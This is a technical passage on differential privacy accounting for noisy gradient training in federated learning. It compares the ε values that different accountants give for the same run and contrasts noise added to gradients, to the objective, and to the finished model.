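Suppose a client has 10,000 records, draws batches of 100, clips gradients at C = 1 and uses a noise multiplier of z = 4. It takes part in 200 rounds of 50 local steps, which makes 10,000 noisy steps and about 100 passes over its data. By the earlier calculation, a single step is 0.5-GDP under substitution if the attacker knows the record was in the batch. The guarantee for the whole run depends on how the privacy losses of the 10,000 steps add up, which is called composition. An accountant is a procedure that computes the total. For this run, the accountants described below give values of ε from about 0.9 to more than 9 at δ = 10⁻⁵, although the client adds the same noise in every case.

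### Charging each step separately

The one-step calculation compares the gradients of two datasets, D and D′, at the same model. In a real run, however, changing one record changes the first gradient and therefore the next model. This changes the gradients of all the other records, so the difference might seem to grow from step to step.

The noise added at every step prevents this. The client computes the model w_j from the starting model and the noisy gradients g̃_0, …, g̃_{j−1}. An observer who has seen those gradients can compute w_j too, and gets the same w_j whether the client holds D or D′. Step j therefore reveals only a new noisy gradient, computed at a model the observer already knows. The one-step bound holds for every model, including w_j, so the accountant can count the privacy loss of each step separately. This is adaptive composition, in which each step may depend on the outputs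 of all earlier steps.

The argument also applies to the models that arrive from the server. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* describes a system in which a client overwrites its local model whenever a new shared model comes in, even in the middle of a batch. The shared model depends on the client's records only through noisy updates that the client has already sent and whose privacy loss is already counted, so using it adds no privacy loss.

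The argument fails without fresh noise at each step. Suppose a client took 50 steps with clipped gradients and added noise only to the final sum. Changing one record would alter the model produced by the first step, and through it every later gradient, so clipping that record's gradient would no longer limit its influence on the sum. For the same reason, *Considerations* requires a client to compute all the gradients in one noisy sum using the same model parameters.

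### Strong composition and the moments accountant

The simplest way to calculate the total privacy loss is to add up the ε and δ values from every step. If each of 10,000 steps had ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, the total would be ε = 100, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

The strong composition theorem gives a much smaller total because the losses partly cancel. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how much more likely that output is under D than under D′. It is positive in some steps and negative in others, so the sum behaves like a random walk with a slight drift. For N steps with the same ε₀ and no δ of their own, the theorem gives

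ε = ε₀·√(2N·ln(1/δ)) + N·ε₀·(e^{ε₀} − 1).

With ε₀ = 0.01, N = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the total is 4.8 + 1.0 = 5.8 instead of 100.

The theorem gives a loose bound for Gaussian noise because it uses only a pair (ε₀, δ₀) for each step. Many mechanisms satisfy the same pair, some of them much worse than Gaussian noise, and the bound has to hold for the worst. Abadi and colleagues used the theorem to calculate ε = 9.34 for the 10,000-record run, under add/remove.

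Their own method, the moments accountant, uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian. Let L be the privacy loss of one step, which is random because the noise and the batch are random. For a positive number λ, the accountant computes the logarithm of the average of e^{λL}, taking the worst case over adjacent datasets. These logarithms simply add up over the steps. If the sum is A(λ), the whole run satisfies

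ε = (A(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ,

and the accountant tries many values of λ and keeps the smallest result. The formula comes from Markov's inequality: if e^{λL} is small on average, then L can only rarely be large.

For the 10,000-record run, ln(1/δ) is 11.5. With λ = 5, the steps add up to A = 0.97, and ε is (0.97 + 11.5)/5 = 2.5. With λ = 19, A is 12.4 and ε falls to 1.26. With λ = 32, A is 34.8 and ε rises to 1.45. Abadi and colleagues report the lowest value, 1.26, which is less than a seventh of the ε that strong composition gives for the same noise.

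The moments accountant's advantage over strong composition grows with the length of the run. After 400 passes instead of 100, the moments accountant gives an ε of 2.55, while strong composition gives 24.22. Quadrupling the number of steps doubles the moments accountant's ε, in line with the square-root growth of a random walk, but multiplies strong composition's ε by 2.6.

### Rényi accounting

Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, generalizes this method. It measures the distance between the output distributions on D and D′ by the Rényi divergence, which for order λ + 1 is the logarithm above divided by λ. Divergences of the same order add up over the steps, and the accountant converts the total into a pair (ε, δ), again choosing the best order.

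Some of the later reductions in ε came from improving this last conversion. For the 10,000-record run, a formula published by Balle and others in 2020 converts the same moments to ε ≈ 1.04 instead of 1.26. The client can report the lower ε without changing its training.

Rényi accounting is convenient because it tracks only one number for each order and can combine steps with different noise or batch sizes. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, finds that it is the dominant choice in that field and that the Opacus and TensorFlow Privacy libraries support it. The review also finds that some studies do not report the accountant or the final privacy budget. The same run can have ε = 9.34 or 1.04 depending on the accountant, so a reader needs to know which one was used, and preferably q, z and the number of steps, to compare two reported values.

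### The Gaussian limit

Composition is simplest under μ-GDP. If every step were μ₀-GDP and involved no sampling, N steps together would be exactly √N·μ₀-GDP. One record can shift the centre of the noise by up to μ₀ standard deviations in each step. Because the noise is independent across steps, the N shifts combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is at most √N·μ₀.

For the 10,000-record run, this would give √10,000 × 0.5 = 50-GDP, which is practically no protection. The run is private only because keeping the batches secret amplifies the guarantee.

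A step with a secret batch is no longer exactly Gaussian, since its output is a mixture of two cases, with and without the record. However, Dong, Roth and Su proved a central limit theorem for privacy: a long series of steps that each reveal very little is nearly as hard to test as a single Gaussian release. For batches of fixed size under substitution, the limit is

μ = q·√(2N·[e^{μ₀²}·Φ(3μ₀/2) + 3Φ(−μ₀/2) − 2]), with μ₀ = 2/z.

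In the run, μ₀ is 0.5, the bracket is 0.197 and q is 0.01, so μ ≈ 0.01 × √(2 × 10,000 × 0.197) ≈ 0.63. An attacker who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate can detect a substituted record at most about 15% of the time. In (ε, δ) notation, the run has ε ≈ 2.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

That is about twice Abadi and colleagues' 1.26. They use add/remove, while the limit formula above uses substitution, which doubles the sensitivity, so the difference doesn't mean that their accountant is better. Under add/remove, the Gaussian approximation is about 0.25-GDP, which corresponds to ε = 0.93 at δ = 10⁻⁵ in a table from *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026).

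### Numerical accountants, and an exception to their advantage

The limit is an approximation for large N and small q and can err in either direction, so a client should not report it as a proven guarantee. Numerical accountants avoid the approximation by computing the full distribution of the privacy loss for one step on a fine grid. They then combine this distribution with itself N times, usually with a fast Fourier transform, and use the result to find ε for the chosen δ. With careful rounding, this ε is a certified upper bound. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) describes this kind of accountant as the tightest available, though it has no closed formula.

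Such an accountant also provides a check on the limit formula's accuracy. For q = 0.01, z = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, reports numerical values of ε = 2.55 after 8,000 steps and 3.75 after 16,000. The limit formula gives 2.56 and 3.76, so it is safe to use for planning the 10,000-record run.

Bok found that, for fixed-size batches under substitution, numerical accountants do not always give tighter privacy bounds than Rényi accountants, even when computing time allows their use. Most researchers had expected them to, because converting a Rényi accountant's result to (ε, δ) always loses some precision, while converting a numerical accountant's result loses none.

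The Rényi accountant can give a smaller ε than the numerical one because the two use different worst cases. A numerical accountant needs one pair of distributions that is at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs on any two adjacent datasets, for every ε at once. With fixed-size batches, the usual candidates each cover only part of the range of ε, so the accountant has to combine two of them, and the resulting overestimate of the privacy loss grows with the number of steps. A Rényi accountant needs a worst case for only one order at a time. Bok worked out that worst case and obtained ε = 2.37 after 8,000 steps and 3.46 after 16,000, about 7% less than the numerical values. At the 10,000-record run's δ of 10⁻⁵, the leading term of Bok's bound gives ε ≈ 2.4.

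In short runs, the numerical bound is smaller instead. With q = 0.0025, z = 4 and 250 steps, it is 0.09, while Bok's bound is 0.21. Both are valid upper bounds for the same training, so a client can compute both and report the smaller.

The values for the 10,000-record run at δ = 10⁻⁵ are:

| Accounting | Convention | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Strong composition | Add/remove | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant | Add/remove | 1.26 |
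| Rényi, with the 2020 conversion | Add/remove | 1.04 |
| Gaussian approximation | Add/remove | 0.93 |
| Gaussian limit | Substitution | 2.6 |
| Rényi, with Bok's bound | Substitution | 2.4 |

### A guarantee for everything the server sees

The calculations so far cover one client's noisy gradients, but an honest-but-curious server sees the whole transcript of training. In October 2026, Pautrel and colleagues proved that this transcript is at least as private as Tτ composed copies of one subsampled noisy step, where T is the number of rounds and τ is the number of local steps per round. The bound depends on the clipping threshold C, the batch size B, the noise, the size of the smallest client and Tτ. It does not depend on the number of clients, how the server combines their messages, or each client's optimiser.

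The transcript, meaning everything the server sees, is a function of the noisy gradients and of random choices that don't depend on the data, such as the starting model and the schedule of participants. By post-processing, it is therefore at least as private as the gradients. If D and D′ differ in one record of one client, the noisy gradients of all the other clients have the same distribution under both, given what came before, so only the affected client's own steps, of which there are at most Tτ, add to the privacy loss.

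The number of clients therefore does not affect this guarantee. A patient whose hospital trains with 99 others has the same privacy bound as one whose hospital trains with two others, if the hospitals use the same settings. The bound also counts the privacy loss from every local step as if the server received the result of each one, although the server receives only one message per round. Whether hiding the intermediate steps justifies a tighter bound is a separate question.

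Since clients differ in size, Pautrel and colleagues use the smallest client's sampling rate and the largest client's number of steps. The resulting bound holds for every record but overstates the privacy loss for most. Their proof also gives each client its own bound, with sampling rate q = B/m_i for a client with m_i records.

For small μ₀, the limit formula reduces to an expression that is easy to use by hand:

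μ ≈ 2C·√(Tτ)/(m·s),

where m is the size of the smallest client and s = zC/B is the standard deviation of the noise on the averaged gradient. The batch size has dropped out. A step on a random batch costs about as much privacy as a step on all m records with the same noise s, because averaging over m records would limit the influence of one record to 2C/m.

For the 10,000-record run, s is 0.04 and the short expression gives 2 × 100/(10,000 × 0.04) = 0.5. The limit formula gives 0.63, so the short expression is a fifth too low. Pautrel and colleagues give a first correction, multiplying by 1 + μ₀/√(2π), which raises the result to 0.60.

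The short form becomes misleading when batches are small. The following values of μ come from the limit formula and keep s at 0.04 and the number of steps at 10,000:

| Batch size | Noise multiplier z | μ over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 16 | 0.53 |

The short form gives 0.5 in all three rows. With batches of 25, an attacker rarely sees a step that used the record, but such a step reveals too much for its rarity to offset.

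#### Less noise than earlier federated accounting

Pautrel and colleagues compared their accounting with that of PriRFed, the earlier method for the same setting. PriRFed summarises each round by a single pair (ε, δ) and then applies strong composition across rounds, so its bound on the total privacy loss is loose in the same way that the moments accountant was meant to fix. Pautrel and colleagues gave PriRFed an advantage in the comparison by using their own, tighter accounting within each of its rounds.

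In one experiment, 50 clients with 5,000 records each searched for the directions in which their combined data vary most. They trained for 200 rounds of 10 steps with batches of 500. Reaching ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ required s = 0.131 under PriRFed's accounting and s = 0.024 under the new accounting. With C ≈ 0.354, the short form gives μ ≈ 0.26 for s = 0.024, which agrees with the conversion by Kulynych and Honkela.

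Across all of Pautrel and colleagues' experiments, the new accounting needed only a sixth to a fifth of the noise that PriRFed's did. In the search for directions, the extra noise left PriRFed's solution 10 to 27 times further from the best possible value. Pautrel and colleagues also trained a classifier on three datasets of brain signals, with ε = 20. Using PriRFed's noise instead of their own lowered accuracy by 12.7, 3.7 and 8.2 percentage points, to within 6 points of random guessing. The two methods clip gradients and add noise in the same way in these experiments, so these losses came entirely from the accounting.

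#### Why small clients are hard to protect

If the client in the running example had 1,000 records instead of 10,000 and kept all its other settings, q would rise to 0.1 and the limit formula would give about 6.3-GDP. This guarantee corresponds to ε ≈ 46 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and allows an attacker to detect a record more than 99.99% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate. The formula is less accurate at this sampling rate, but a more exact one would not make the guarantee useful.

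Privacy is worse for the small client partly because it reuses its records more often, passing over its data 1,000 times compared with the large client's 100. If the small client stopped after 100 passes, or 1,000 steps, it would have about 2-GDP. An attacker could still detect a record up to 64% of the time at the same false alarm rate.

In a federation of one large hospital and one small clinic, the same training plan can therefore give the hospital's patients 0.63-GDP and the clinic's patients 6.3-GDP. The federation as a whole then has 6.3-GDP. The brain-signal experiments had this problem because their clients held between 277 and 1,326 training records. Pautrel and colleagues used values of ε from 5 to 20, which they present as a basis for comparing methods, not as tight guarantees.

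### Choosing the noise scale

A client needs a privacy target before it can choose the noise scale. Existing recommendations mostly concern ε with δ = 0, so Kulynych and Honkela looked for the μ that gives an attacker the same success. The answer depends on how they measure success, but they suggest μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious general rule and μ ≈ ε/3 where very unlikely events can be ignored. Under the cautious rule, an organisation whose standard is ε = 1 with δ = 0 would aim for μ = 0.2, and the 10,000-record run is comparable to ε ≈ 3.

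Caution is needed with attackers who raise very few false alarms. At μ = 0.5, an attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand can detect 0.5% of members, 4.8 times as many as by guessing. At μ = 1, the attacker can detect 1.8% of members, 18 times as many as by guessing. These rates are low, but if half of the candidates were members, most of the attacker's few alarms would be correct.

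Turning the short form around gives the noise for a target μ:

s ≈ 2C·√(Tτ)/(m·μ), or z ≈ 2B·√(Tτ)/(m·μ).

The required noise therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps and is inversely proportional to both the number of records and the target μ. Quadrupling the steps or halving the data requires about twice the noise. Extra steps have the same effect whether they come from more rounds or longer rounds.

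A client can use the limit formula to refine these estimates. Each row below changes one thing in the 10,000-record run and keeps batches of 100:

| Run | Target μ | z required | Noise s on the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.63 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Twice as many steps | 0.63 | 5.3 | 0.053 |
| Four times as many steps | 0.63 | 7.2 | 0.072 |
| Stricter target | 0.2 | 10.8 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 records | 0.63 | 33 | 0.33 |

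The increases are slightly smaller than the square-root rule predicts because the short form becomes more accurate as z rises. For example, the rule would give z = 8 for four times as many steps.

Pautrel and colleagues saw this growth in practice. For one of the brain-signal datasets and ε = 5, training for 100, 200 and 400 rounds required s = 0.037, 0.051 and 0.071, so each doubling raised the noise by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of 2. Halving or doubling the number of rounds changed the accuracy of their main model by no more than 2 points on the two datasets they tested, so the benefit of longer training roughly offset the harm from the extra noise.

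To choose the final z, a client should guess a value, compute ε with a certified accountant, and raise or lower z until ε meets the target. *DP-DocLDM* (2025), which trains generators of document images, uses standard numerical optimisation to find the noise for ε = 1, 5 and 10. Pautrel and colleagues use the same approach with a numerical accountant and use the limit formula only for interpretation.

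The client should fix the noise and the number of steps before training starts. Ordinary accountants rely on the privacy settings not depending on earlier outputs, and Abadi and colleagues fixed theirs in advance because other researchers had pointed out the risks of adjusting them during training. The accountant also covers only the runs that the client enters. Pautrel and colleagues, for example, tuned their learning rates and batch sizes on the data and state that their reported ε excludes the privacy loss from this tuning.

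### Can the noise stay the same as the rounds increase?

One group of researchers disputes the square-root rule. van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Bringing Differential Private SGD to Practice*, propose "pro-active DP", in which a client chooses its settings in advance from a closed formula. They argue that ordinary accountants only keep track of what the client has spent. This objection has lost most of its force, since software can now run an accountant in reverse, but a simple formula would still be useful on small devices. Theirs is

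z = √(2(ε + ln(1/δ))/ε).

The theorem's formula for the noise scale z does not include the number of rounds. For ε = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives z = 7.7 for any number of rounds that satisfies the theorem's conditions. Van Dijk and colleagues say the intuition that longer training needs more noise is incorrect.

The theorem requires ε below 0.5, δ of at most one over the number of records, and at least 10,000 records. Its most important condition sets a minimum number of rounds. In the algorithm, the client sends one noisy gradient sum per round, so each round is a single noisy step. For a constant batch size, the number of steps N must be at least γk²/ε, where k is the number of passes over the data and γ is a constant slightly above 2 in favourable cases.

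This looks like a minimum, and van Dijk and colleagues read it as permission to add rounds freely. But k depends on N. A client that keeps its batch size makes k = qN passes in N steps. Substituting this into the condition gives

N ≤ ε/(γq²).

For a fixed batch size, this minimum limits how many steps the theorem covers. With q = 0.01, ε = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the constant γ is about 3.7 and the limit is about 1,100 steps. The 10,000-record run is nine times as long, so the theorem does not cover it.

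Beyond the limit, the same noise is no longer enough. With z = 7.7 and q = 0.01 under add/remove, the Gaussian approximation gives ε ≈ 0.13 after 1,000 steps, 0.45 after 10,000 and 0.97 after 40,000. The formula's noise is more than enough at first, so the client can add some rounds without raising it, but the privacy loss grows with every step and passes the target of 0.4 before 10,000 steps.

More rounds do give more privacy at the same z if the client adds them by splitting the same work into smaller batches. For example, 10 passes over 10,000 records can take 1,000 steps with batches of 100, or 10,000 steps with batches of 10. With the smaller batches, each record is a tenth as likely to be in a given batch, and the total μ at z = 7.7 falls from about 0.041 to 0.013.

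z measures the noise on the sum of the gradients, but each model update uses their average. The noise on the average is 0.077 with batches of 100 and 0.77 with batches of 10. Over the whole run, the client adds up the same number of clipped gradients with the smaller batches but adds noise ten times as often, so the accumulated noise is √10, or about 3.2, times as large. Experiments by van Dijk and colleagues show this effect. At ε ≈ 0.05 and z = 19.2, batches of a single record allowed the most rounds but gave poor accuracy, while batches of 26 worked well.

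Van Dijk and colleagues write that the number of passes cannot grow arbitrarily large, so the number of rounds cannot either without exceeding the privacy budget. Their result is best understood as giving a range within which one noise multiplier is enough for several training plans. The square-root rule still applies to a client that wants to train longer on the same data with the same batch size.

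*Considerations*, a later paper by two of the same authors, van Dijk and Nguyen, gives a guarantee that does weaken with longer training. For a client that divides its data into separate batches for each pass, the guarantee is roughly (√k/σ)-GDP after k passes, where σ is z/2. For the 10,000-record run this would be √100/2 = 5-GDP. The figure is much higher than 0.63 because the bound counts one full step on the record in every pass and includes no benefit from secret batches. Such a client would need about eight times the noise, z ≈ 32, to claim 0.63-GDP under this bound.

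## How noise on gradients differs from noise on the model or on the objective

A client could also add noise only once. Mohammadi, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy Meets Federated Learning under Communication Constraints*, distinguish three methods by when the noise is added. Output perturbation trains the model normally and adds noise to the finished parameters. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the loss and releases the model that minimises the noisy loss. Gradient perturbation adds noise at every training step, as in the previous two sections. Mohammadi and colleagues call it the prevailing method because it also works for non-convex problems, which include training neural networks. For simpler models, the client can use any of the three methods.

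Logistic regression is a good test case because all three methods apply to it. The model predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1, from the sign of w·x, where x is the record's list of features. The client looks for the w that minimises

J(w) = (1/m)·Σ ln(1 + e^{−y_i(w·x_i)}) + (Λ/2)·‖w‖².

The last term, the regulariser, penalises large parameters, and Λ sets its strength. If the client scales every x to a length of at most 1, no record's loss has a gradient longer than 1, so clipping at C = 1 changes nothing. In the calculations below, the client has m = 10,000 records, uses Λ = 0.01 and aims for 0.63-GDP under substitution, the same guarantee as the 10,000-record run in the previous section.

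### Noise on the finished model

For output perturbation, the client must bound how far one record can move the minimum of J. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2011) derived this bound from strong convexity in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*. The regulariser makes J curve upwards by at least Λ in every direction, so at distance r from the minimum, the gradient of J has length at least Λr.

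Let w* be the minimum for dataset D and v* the minimum for D′. At v*, the gradient for D′ is zero. Exchanging one record changes the average gradient by at most 2/m, so the gradient for D at v* has a length of at most 2/m. It also has a length of at least Λ‖v* − w*‖. Therefore

‖v* − w*‖ ≤ 2/(mΛ).

With m = 10,000 records (Chaudhuri and colleagues write n for m) and Λ = 0.01, the sensitivity is 0.02, and 0.63-GDP requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02/0.63 ≈ 0.032 per coordinate. Chaudhuri and colleagues used a different noise distribution, which gives a guarantee with δ = 0. The typical length of their noise vector grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while the length of a Gaussian noise vector grows with the square root of that number.

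Their proof requires a convex, differentiable loss with bounded gradients and a strongly convex regulariser. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) removes the differentiability condition, which extends output perturbation to support vector machines. The client does not need to reach the exact minimum. If it stops when the gradient of J is shorter than some tolerance t, its model is within t/Λ of the minimum, and the sensitivity rises by at most 2t/Λ. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would add 1% in this example. The client may release only the final noisy model, because the bound does not cover intermediate models.

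The weakness of the method is its dependence on Λ:

| Λ | Sensitivity | Noise per coordinate for 0.63-GDP | Length of the noise with 100 parameters | Greatest possible length of w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0032 | 0.032 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.032 | 0.32 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 37 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 3.2 | 32 | 118 |

The last column follows from comparing w* with the model w = 0, whose loss is ln 2. Since w* does at least as well, (Λ/2)‖w*‖² cannot exceed ln 2. A smaller Λ allows w* to have a larger norm, but the noise grows faster than that norm can.

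Clients often want a small Λ. *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best choice in theory is on the order of 1/√m, but that practitioners often go lower, down to about 1/m. At Λ = 1/m, the sensitivity is 2 regardless of the number of records, so collecting more data would not reduce the noise.

For a neural network there is no such bound. Suppose a model has one parameter and its average loss is (w² − 1)² + a·w, where a is an average over the records. When a is close to 0, the curve has two valleys, near −1 and +1, and the sign of a determines which is deeper. A single record among a million can change that sign and move the minimum by about 2. Regularisation restores the bound only when Λ exceeds 4, but the curve then has a single minimum close to 0, where the model has learned nothing.

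### Noise on the objective

Chaudhuri and colleagues also developed objective perturbation. The client draws a random vector b with one entry per parameter, minimises J(w) + (b·w)/m, and releases the minimiser. The added term tilts the loss in a random direction.

The privacy argument works backwards from the released model w. The gradient of the tilted loss is zero at its minimum, so

b = −(sum of the records' gradients at w) − mΛw.

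For each of D and D′, exactly one value of the noise b could have produced w. The gap between these two values is the difference between the old record's gradient and the new one's, which has length at most 2. The noise therefore only has to hide a shift of at most 2 in a sum of gradients, however small Λ is.

Λ affects ε through a smaller correction. The density of possible models around w depends on the curvature of the loss there, which one record changes slightly. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that this changes the probability density of w by a factor of at most (1 + c/(mΛ))², where c is the largest second derivative of the loss, 1/4 for logistic regression. In the example, the factor is 1.005, which adds 0.005 to ε. Even at Λ = 1/m, it adds only about 0.45. If the correction would use up the whole privacy budget, their algorithm increases the regularisation.

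Objective perturbation gains its advantage over output perturbation in directions where the data constrain the model. The tilt shifts the minimum by about b/(mh) in a direction where J has curvature h. If the records add no curvature, h equals Λ and the shift is as large as under output perturbation, but if they raise h to 0.1, the shift is ten times smaller. Chaudhuri and colleagues found objective perturbation generally more accurate than output perturbation, in their bounds and in experiments on public datasets.

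In exchange, the proof places stricter conditions on the loss, which must be convex and twice differentiable with a bounded second derivative. This excludes the standard support vector machine unless the client smooths its loss. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, found a further condition that published proofs had overlooked for a decade. The shift that b has to hide is a difference of gradients at w, and w depends on b. In a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression, the loss depends on w only through w·x, so each record's gradient points along x and b can change its direction only by reversing it. For other convex losses, the guarantee worsens as the number of parameters grows.

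#### When the client stops before the minimum

The formula for b holds only at the exact minimum, but numerical optimisers stop before reaching it. Approximate Minima Perturbation (AMP), which Iyengar and others proposed in 2019, solves this by adding noise a second time. The client stops optimising once the gradient of the tilted loss is below a tolerance, then adds Gaussian noise to the parameters. Redberg and colleagues treat the result as two releases: the exact minimiser, which b protects, and the small remaining error, whose length is limited by strong convexity.

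Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, showed that the second noise is unnecessary for generalised linear models. Their client draws the random tilt once, takes N ordinary gradient steps over all its records and releases the last model. They prove that after enough steps each released model again corresponds to exactly one tilt within the range that matters, and they bound how far the tilts for D and D′ can differ. The error from stopping early shrinks geometrically with N. The proof requires strong convexity, a limit on how fast the curvature changes, a step size below a known maximum and a starting point that doesn't depend on the noise, because a start proportional to the tilt can cancel it and expose the data completely.

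In their example, a client with a million records, 10,000 features and Λ = 0.01 obtains ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁷ after 1,319 steps, or after 519 with a more precise version of the bound. For the running client with 100 features, their simpler condition requires about 1,080 steps. If each entry of b has a standard deviation of 3.2 (2/0.63), the bound gives ε ≈ 2.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Exact 0.63-GDP corresponds to ε ≈ 2.6, so the proof adds little to ε. However, this takes 1,080 passes over the data, compared with 100 in the noisy run of the previous section.

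### Noise at every step

With gradient perturbation, the client only has to limit each record's contribution to a single step. Clipping does this for any model and any loss whose gradient the client can compute. The client may release every noisy gradient and intermediate model, and stop at any step up to the number its privacy accounting covers.

| | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation | Gradient perturbation |
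|---|---|---|---|
| What the client bounds | Movement of the finished model: 2/(mΛ) | Change in the gradient sum at the released model: 2, plus a curvature term | Change in each step's clipped gradient sum: 2C |
| Convex loss | Required | Required | Not required |
| Strong convexity | Required | Required | Not required |
| Exact minimum | Small error allowed | Required, except with AMP or the 2026 analysis | Not required |
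| What the client may release | Final noisy model | Final model | All noisy gradients and models |

This generality does not make gradient perturbation the most accurate method for logistic regression. In the 10,000-record run, each averaged gradient carries noise of 0.04 per coordinate. Near the minimum, in a direction with curvature h, each step shrinks the noise already in the model by a factor of 1 − ηh and adds fresh noise of 0.04η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the noise in the final model compares as follows:

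| Method, at about 0.63-GDP | Noise where h = 0.01 | Noise where h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Objective perturbation | 0.032 | 0.0032 |
| Gradient perturbation | 0.026 | 0.009 |

An error in a steep direction raises the loss more than an equal error in a flat one. Output perturbation does worst because it adds the same noise in both directions. Objective perturbation does best in the steep direction. Gradient perturbation has slightly less noise in the flat direction, but it covers only 63% of the distance to the minimum there in 10,000 steps at this learning rate. A higher learning rate would cover more of the distance but leave more noise.

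### The evidence from theory and experiments

Yu and colleagues argue that gradient perturbation is better than earlier theory suggested. For strongly convex losses, the best earlier bounds on its excess loss were no lower than those for objective perturbation. Both bounds divided by the smallest curvature of the loss, which can be as low as Λ for regularised logistic regression.

Yu and colleagues improve the bound for gradient perturbation by replacing the smallest curvature with an "expected curvature" that is usually close to the average over all directions. Gaussian noise pushes the model equally in all directions, so if the noise is large enough, the pull back towards the minimum depends on the average curvature. In linear regression on four public datasets, the average curvature was between 60 and 26,000 times the smallest. Yu and colleagues argue that output and objective perturbation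 cannot benefit in the same way because these methods add no fresh noise at each training step.

This comparison is between upper bounds, so the method with the smaller bound may not have the smaller actual error. The bound for objective perturbation uses the curvature of the flattest direction for every direction, although the random linear term moves the model much less in directions of high curvature.

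Yu and colleagues also trained logistic regression, and its multi-class version for the handwritten digits of MNIST, on four datasets of about 45,000 to 72,000 records. They used ε = 0.1 for the datasets with two classes and ε = 1 for MNIST, set δ to one over the square of the number of records, and averaged 20 runs. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Adult | MNIST | Real-sim | RCV1 |
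|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 84.8 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| Objective perturbation (AMP) | 79.3 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 |
| Output perturbation | 77.4 | 69.4 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Noise at every step, random batches | 80.4 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| Noise at every step, all records | 80.9 | 88.6 | 76.1 | 74.9 |

Adding noise at every step gave the best result on all four datasets. The gap was largest on MNIST because AMP and the output method could not handle ten classes directly, which required training several two-class models and dividing the privacy budget among them. On Adult and Real-sim, noisy steps on random batches beat AMP by only about one point.

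Iyengar and others had found DP-SGD less accurate on the same datasets than Yu and colleagues did. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to their numerical accountant, which allowed less noise for the same ε, and to a learning rate that fell during training. The comparison between methods therefore depends partly on how carefully the experimenter runs each one.

#### The price of tuning

Redberg and colleagues object that such comparisons usually leave out the privacy loss from choosing the learning rate. A client that trains with ten learning rates and keeps the best model has used its records ten times. With objective perturbation, the client can try many learning rates on the same perturbed objective without further privacy loss, because the guarantee depends on how close the final model is to the minimum, not on how the optimiser reached it.

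They tested this by comparing AMP, with added gradient clipping, against two versions of DP-SGD. The "dishonest" version chose among ten learning rates without counting the privacy cost. The "honest" version counted it, using the best available bound for private selection. DP-SGD trained for 60 passes with batches of 256 on average, at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the accuracies are averages over ten trials:

| Dataset and ε | Dishonest DP-SGD | Objective perturbation | Honest DP-SGD |
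|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-L, 0.1 | 93.85% | 90.05% | 77.34% |
| Synthetic-L, 1 | 95.25% | 94.50% | 93.15% |
| Synthetic-L, 8 | 95.43% | 95.30% | 95.17% |
| Adult, 0.1 | 81.61% | 81.37% | 78.32% |
| Adult, 1 | 83.54% | 83.18% | 82.40% |
| Adult, 8 | 84.19% | 83.99% | 83.66% |

If the privacy loss from tuning is ignored, DP-SGD is always ahead, as it was in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Once that loss is included, objective perturbation leads in every row, by almost 13 points on the synthetic data at ε = 0.1 and by a fraction of a point at ε = 8. Redberg and colleagues acknowledge that they had to use Rényi accounting, which is not the tightest method for DP-SGD, because the bounds for private tuning rely on it. The "dishonest" column, which omits the privacy loss from tuning, is the right one for a client that can take its learning rate from public data.

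### Noise on a finished local update

In federated learning, the natural form of output perturbation is for the client to take τ ordinary steps and add noise once, to the finished update. The client must then bound how much one record can change that update, even if it clips every gradient.

Suppose two runs start from the server's model and draw the same batches, but one record differs. The models stay identical until a batch contains that record. At that step, the averaged gradients differ by at most 2C/B and the models move apart by at most 2ηC/B. From then on, the client computes every record's gradient at two different models. For a neural network, it cannot rule out that all these gradients point in opposite directions in the two runs, so each later step can add up to 2ηC. The worst case over τ steps is

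2ηC/B + 2ηC(τ − 1),

which is nearly 2ητC. The batch size, which divides one record's influence in a single step, gives almost no protection over many steps.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, obtain the same growth for noise on the uploaded model. With a constant learning rate, their bound on the change the data cause within one round is proportional to the number of local steps. If the learning rate falls as one over the step number within each round, the bound grows only logarithmically. A second factor, (1 + ηL)^τ, where L limits how fast the gradient can change, multiplies any difference between the models at the start of the round.

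Fresh noise at every step avoids the problem because the client can calculate the privacy loss of each step at a model the observer already knows, as the previous section explained. By the square-root rule, μ then grows only as √τ if the noise per step stays constant, whereas it grows in proportion to τ with constant noise on the finished update. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Auddy, Peng and Paul, 2026) derives the same noise scale as the short form in the previous section, for clients that use all their records at every local step.

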